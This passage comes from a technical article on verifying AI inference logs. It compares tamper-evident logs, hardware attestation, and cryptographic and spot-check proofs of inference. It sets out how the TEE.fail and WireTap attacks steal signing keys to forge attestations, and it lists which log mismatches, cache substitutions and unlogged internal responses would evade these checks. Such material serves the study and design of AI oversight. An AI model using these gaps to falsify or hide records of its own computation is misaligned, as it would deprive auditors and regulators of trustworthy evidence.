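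Parts of this are already in use. Intel operates Trust Authority, which can attest a protected virtual machine and an Nvidia GPU together. It checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's verification service, checks the signature on Nvidia's reply, and returns both results in one signed token. This covers the machine, but the operator's own software still has to tie each response to a log entry. noze also describes a design that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025 and called a sketch. In it, a server releases keys to a machine only if every boot stage matches the expected digest.

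Attestation adds little computing overhead. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100, where the protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 percent with one.

### The 2025 attacks on attested hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that steals the keys used to make these signatures. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack uses a device inside the server to read all traffic to its DDR5 memory, and that the device can be built from ordinary electronics for under $1,000.

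That traffic is encrypted, but the same data always produces the same encrypted text, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. The TEE.Fail researchers used this to match encrypted values to known data, recover the one-time numbers used in signatures, and reconstruct private keys from those numbers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, by aggregoctt, notes that random variation in the encryption would have prevented the matching.

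The researchers obtained keys from both Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases from fully updated machines with trusted status. They also showed that an attacker can use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads with no protection. An operator who did this could alter the serving program, sign false log entries, and still pass the museum's checks.

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on older machines with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and receive its shared secret.

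The vendors didn't offer a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope despite the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement when Cybersecurity Help published its account. Nvidia's paper on the H100 had already listed sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, according to noze.

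This exclusion is tolerable for an operator who worries about remote hackers, but it is a much bigger problem for an outsider who doubts the operator. An operator that owns its servers has the access the attack needs. Attestation is stronger evidence if the machines are in another company's data centre, since forging a record would then require both companies to cooperate.

### Proofs that need no trusted machine

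A cryptographic proof of inference replaces trust in the hardware with mathematics. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output $y$ for an input $x$, it supplies a proof $\pi$. In the notation of Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, anyone can then compute

$$\mathrm{Verify}(A,\ x,\ y,\ \mathrm{Com}(W),\ \pi) \in \{\text{accept},\ \text{reject}\},$$

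where $A$ is the public architecture and $W$ the hidden weights. The check accepts if the architecture, run with the committed weights on $x$, produces $y$.

It may seem odd that checking a computation can take less work than repeating it. A classic test for matrix multiplication shows how. Suppose that a provider claims

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

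The verifier picks a random vector, such as $(1, 2)$. Multiplying it by the second matrix gives $(17, 23)$, and multiplying that by the first gives $(63, 143)$. The claimed product also turns $(1, 2)$ into $(63, 143)$, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 145 and the claim would fail. A wrong product can pass if the verifier happens to pick the wrong vector, but this is very unlikely if the vector's entries are drawn from a large range of numbers. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing the product the usual way. Proof systems for language models apply related random tests to every layer, and use commitments so that the verifier doesn't need the weights.

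Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another, DeepProve. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong reduced the work by proving only a sample of the model's blocks. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) each present a newer system that proves the whole computation on large models. Anthropic's system is called FlashProve.

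| System | Model and length | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| Lim and Yong's | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 blocks | 1,259 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

The results in the table come from different hardware, so it shows progress only roughly. Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

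*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, in which the provider puts the model's activations into a Merkle tree and reveals a few of them. Committing to all the activations takes 5.8 milliseconds, and verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But the method's security depends on an assumption about how activations differ between models, which is a weaker basis than the cryptography behind zkLLM.

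Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of tokens, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so it reveals some information beyond the truth of the claim. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default its proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the text so far. An option checks every token of a stored reply, by a looser standard. If an agent's 200-token response deletes a directory, the default proof would establish very little about that response.

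Both systems also have to replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, since a proof needs one exact answer and floating-point rounding varies from run to run. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most probable token at 86.3 percent of positions. An operator therefore has to serve the whole-number version to customers for the proof to apply to the responses they receive.

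A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are any good. Gong and colleagues point out that weights can make the computation trivial even when the architecture looks large. A regulator who tests a model before release should get the commitment at the same time and check that later proofs refer to it.

### FlashProve-Next

Song's system leaves the serving program's floating-point arithmetic in place and proves only a random sample of the computation. Song is an independent researcher, and the project is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve.

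Before serving anyone, the provider publishes a commitment called `model_id`. It covers the weights in the form the server uses, the number formats, the tokenizer and templates, hidden system prompts, the sampling rule and its secret key, and a limit on the rounding error of each operation. Customers can't read the hidden prompts, but the proof fails if the provider changes them for one customer.

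While the model answers, software records the inputs and outputs of its matrix multiplications and attention steps. The provider puts this recording into a Merkle tree. A hash chain links the turns of a conversation, and each link covers the request, the response and the hidden reasoning that later turns will use. The customer sends a fresh random number with each request so that the provider can't pass off a stored answer as a new one.

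The spot check then works as follows:

1. The provider sends a digest that fixes the recording and the response.
2. The customer or auditor saves the digest, and only then reveals a random seed.
3. The seed selects blocks of computation, with costlier blocks more likely to come up, and some of the generated tokens.
4. The provider proves that each selected block's output follows from its recorded inputs and the committed weights, within the rounding limit, and that each selected token obeys the sampling rule.

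The samples come from three separate pools: computation on the input, computation on the generated text, and the generated tokens. If all computation were in one pool, a provider could cheat where it was most profitable. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer takes only about 5 percent of the computation, so a cheap model could write the whole answer with little effect on the total.

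If a share $\sigma$ of a pool is bad, the chance that $k$ samples all miss it is $(1-\sigma)^k$. With the default $\sigma = 0.5$ and 51 samples per pool, this chance is $2^{-51}$. A provider with $2^{30}$ attempts, about a billion, would have at most a $2^{-21}$ chance of succeeding. Another mode selects samples using a hash of the recording instead of the customer's seed. The provider could retry in private in this mode, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which requires 105 samples per pool.

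The proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Including preparation, it took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the model took to answer. The proof is 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 11 seconds. The 315-sample version took 3,878 seconds on a smaller GPU, for a response that had taken under 4 seconds to generate. Song also tested a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six samples.

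In a separate test with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest response and rejected all 13 forgeries. These included a shortened context, an altered hidden prompt and an altered reply, the kinds of mismatch a log-keeper most wants to find.

### What FlashProve-Next leaves unproved

At the default thresholds, the guarantee would still hold if just under half of the computation in each pool and just under half of the generated tokens were wrong on every response. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, so the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

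The spot check will often catch smaller faults than the guarantee covers, because one bad sample is enough to fail a proof. If 10 percent of a pool is bad, 51 samples will all miss the bad part with a probability of $0.9^{51}$, or about 0.5 percent. This helps only if the auditor allows just one attempt per response, because a provider who can retry freely would pass after about 200 attempts on average.

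Small state mismatches are harder to detect by sampling. In the shared-cache tests described earlier, 33 tokens of another adapter's state caused most of the loss in accuracy. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, they would make up about 0.33 percent of the input pool, so 51 samples would include at least one of them about 15 percent of the time. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single flipped bit.

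Version 1 doesn't cover text that other models write, including reasoning summaries and compaction. A proof about the museum agent's decision to publish wouldn't show how a separate model produced the summary, or that the summary left out a rule. This matters most for encrypted summaries, which customers can't read. Song suggests that the provider commit to the summarising model separately, so that it gets its own proofs. Version 1 also doesn't prove that tool results are true.

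A proof shows that the provider has a recording consistent with the commitment, but not that the server used that recording to answer. A provider could answer from a faulty cache, run prefill again on the logged tokens, and prove the clean run instead. A replay wouldn't detect this either. The substitution would work only if the logged tokens also satisfied the sampling rule in the clean run, so the fault would have had little or no effect on that response.

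Honest providers can also fail verification. With PyTorch's default settings, some matrix multiplications on long inputs rounded more coarsely than the commitment allowed, and 2,268 of 3,024 recorded rows were outside the limit. Stricter settings fixed this but reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent. Recording reduced throughput by a further 1 to 13 percent on the 4-billion-parameter model, with the largest losses on long contexts.

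### How the approaches compare

| | Tamper-evident log | Attested hardware | Sable and FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must trust | The operator, when it writes each entry | The chip makers, whoever can open the server, and the attested program | The cryptography and the verifying program | The same, and the limits on rounding error |
| What it proves about the input | The entry hasn't changed since publication | The attested program processed these tokens, if it signs them | The tokens it checks follow from this input | The same for sampled tokens, including hidden prompts and reasoning |
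| What it proves about the state | Nothing | A known program computed it, correctly or not | Correct for the whole-number model | More than half of each pool is correct |
| Cost | A few hashes per entry | 3 to 15 percent of throughput | 41 to 95 times the original computation | About 103 times, on a very small model |
| Readiness | Usable now | Hardware in service, but operators must build the link to the log | Working prototypes | Early prototype |

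An operator should start with the Merkle tree, because it adds almost no overhead and the stronger methods need it. A proof about one response is of little use if the operator can later replace the matching log entry. Once the tree is in place, attested servers could sign every entry, and proofs could cover a random sample.

The operator has to publish the root before the auditor chooses which responses to examine. Proving a response costs 103 times as much as generating it, so proving 1 percent of responses would roughly double the computing bill. Proving 0.1 percent would add only about 10 percent, but a sample that small would have just a 26 percent chance of including at least one of 300 bad responses.

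Replays with TOPLOC or DiFR take far less computation, but the auditor needs the weights. One compromise is to run the replay on attested hardware that gives the auditor the score without revealing the weights. Because of TEE.fail, neither the auditor nor the operator should have unsupervised access to that machine.

Even with all of this in place, several mismatches would pass:

- **A log kept somewhere else.** The signed record covers the request that reached the server. If the museum's monitor reads the harness's own history, it may still see text that the harness removed before sending. The museum has to compare the digest of its logged request with the one in the signed record.
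- **Removal that the rules allow.** If the committed template strips old reasoning, a proof will confirm that the server stripped it correctly. A transcript that still displays the reasoning remains misleading.
- **A brief fault in the state.** The attested program may sign an answer affected by a flipped bit, and a spot check will probably select other blocks.
- **A response that nobody logged.** Customers who hold receipts can notice a missing entry. Nobody outside holds receipts for the agents that an AI company uses internally, so a regulator would have to account for all of the company's machines, including those that never serve a customer.
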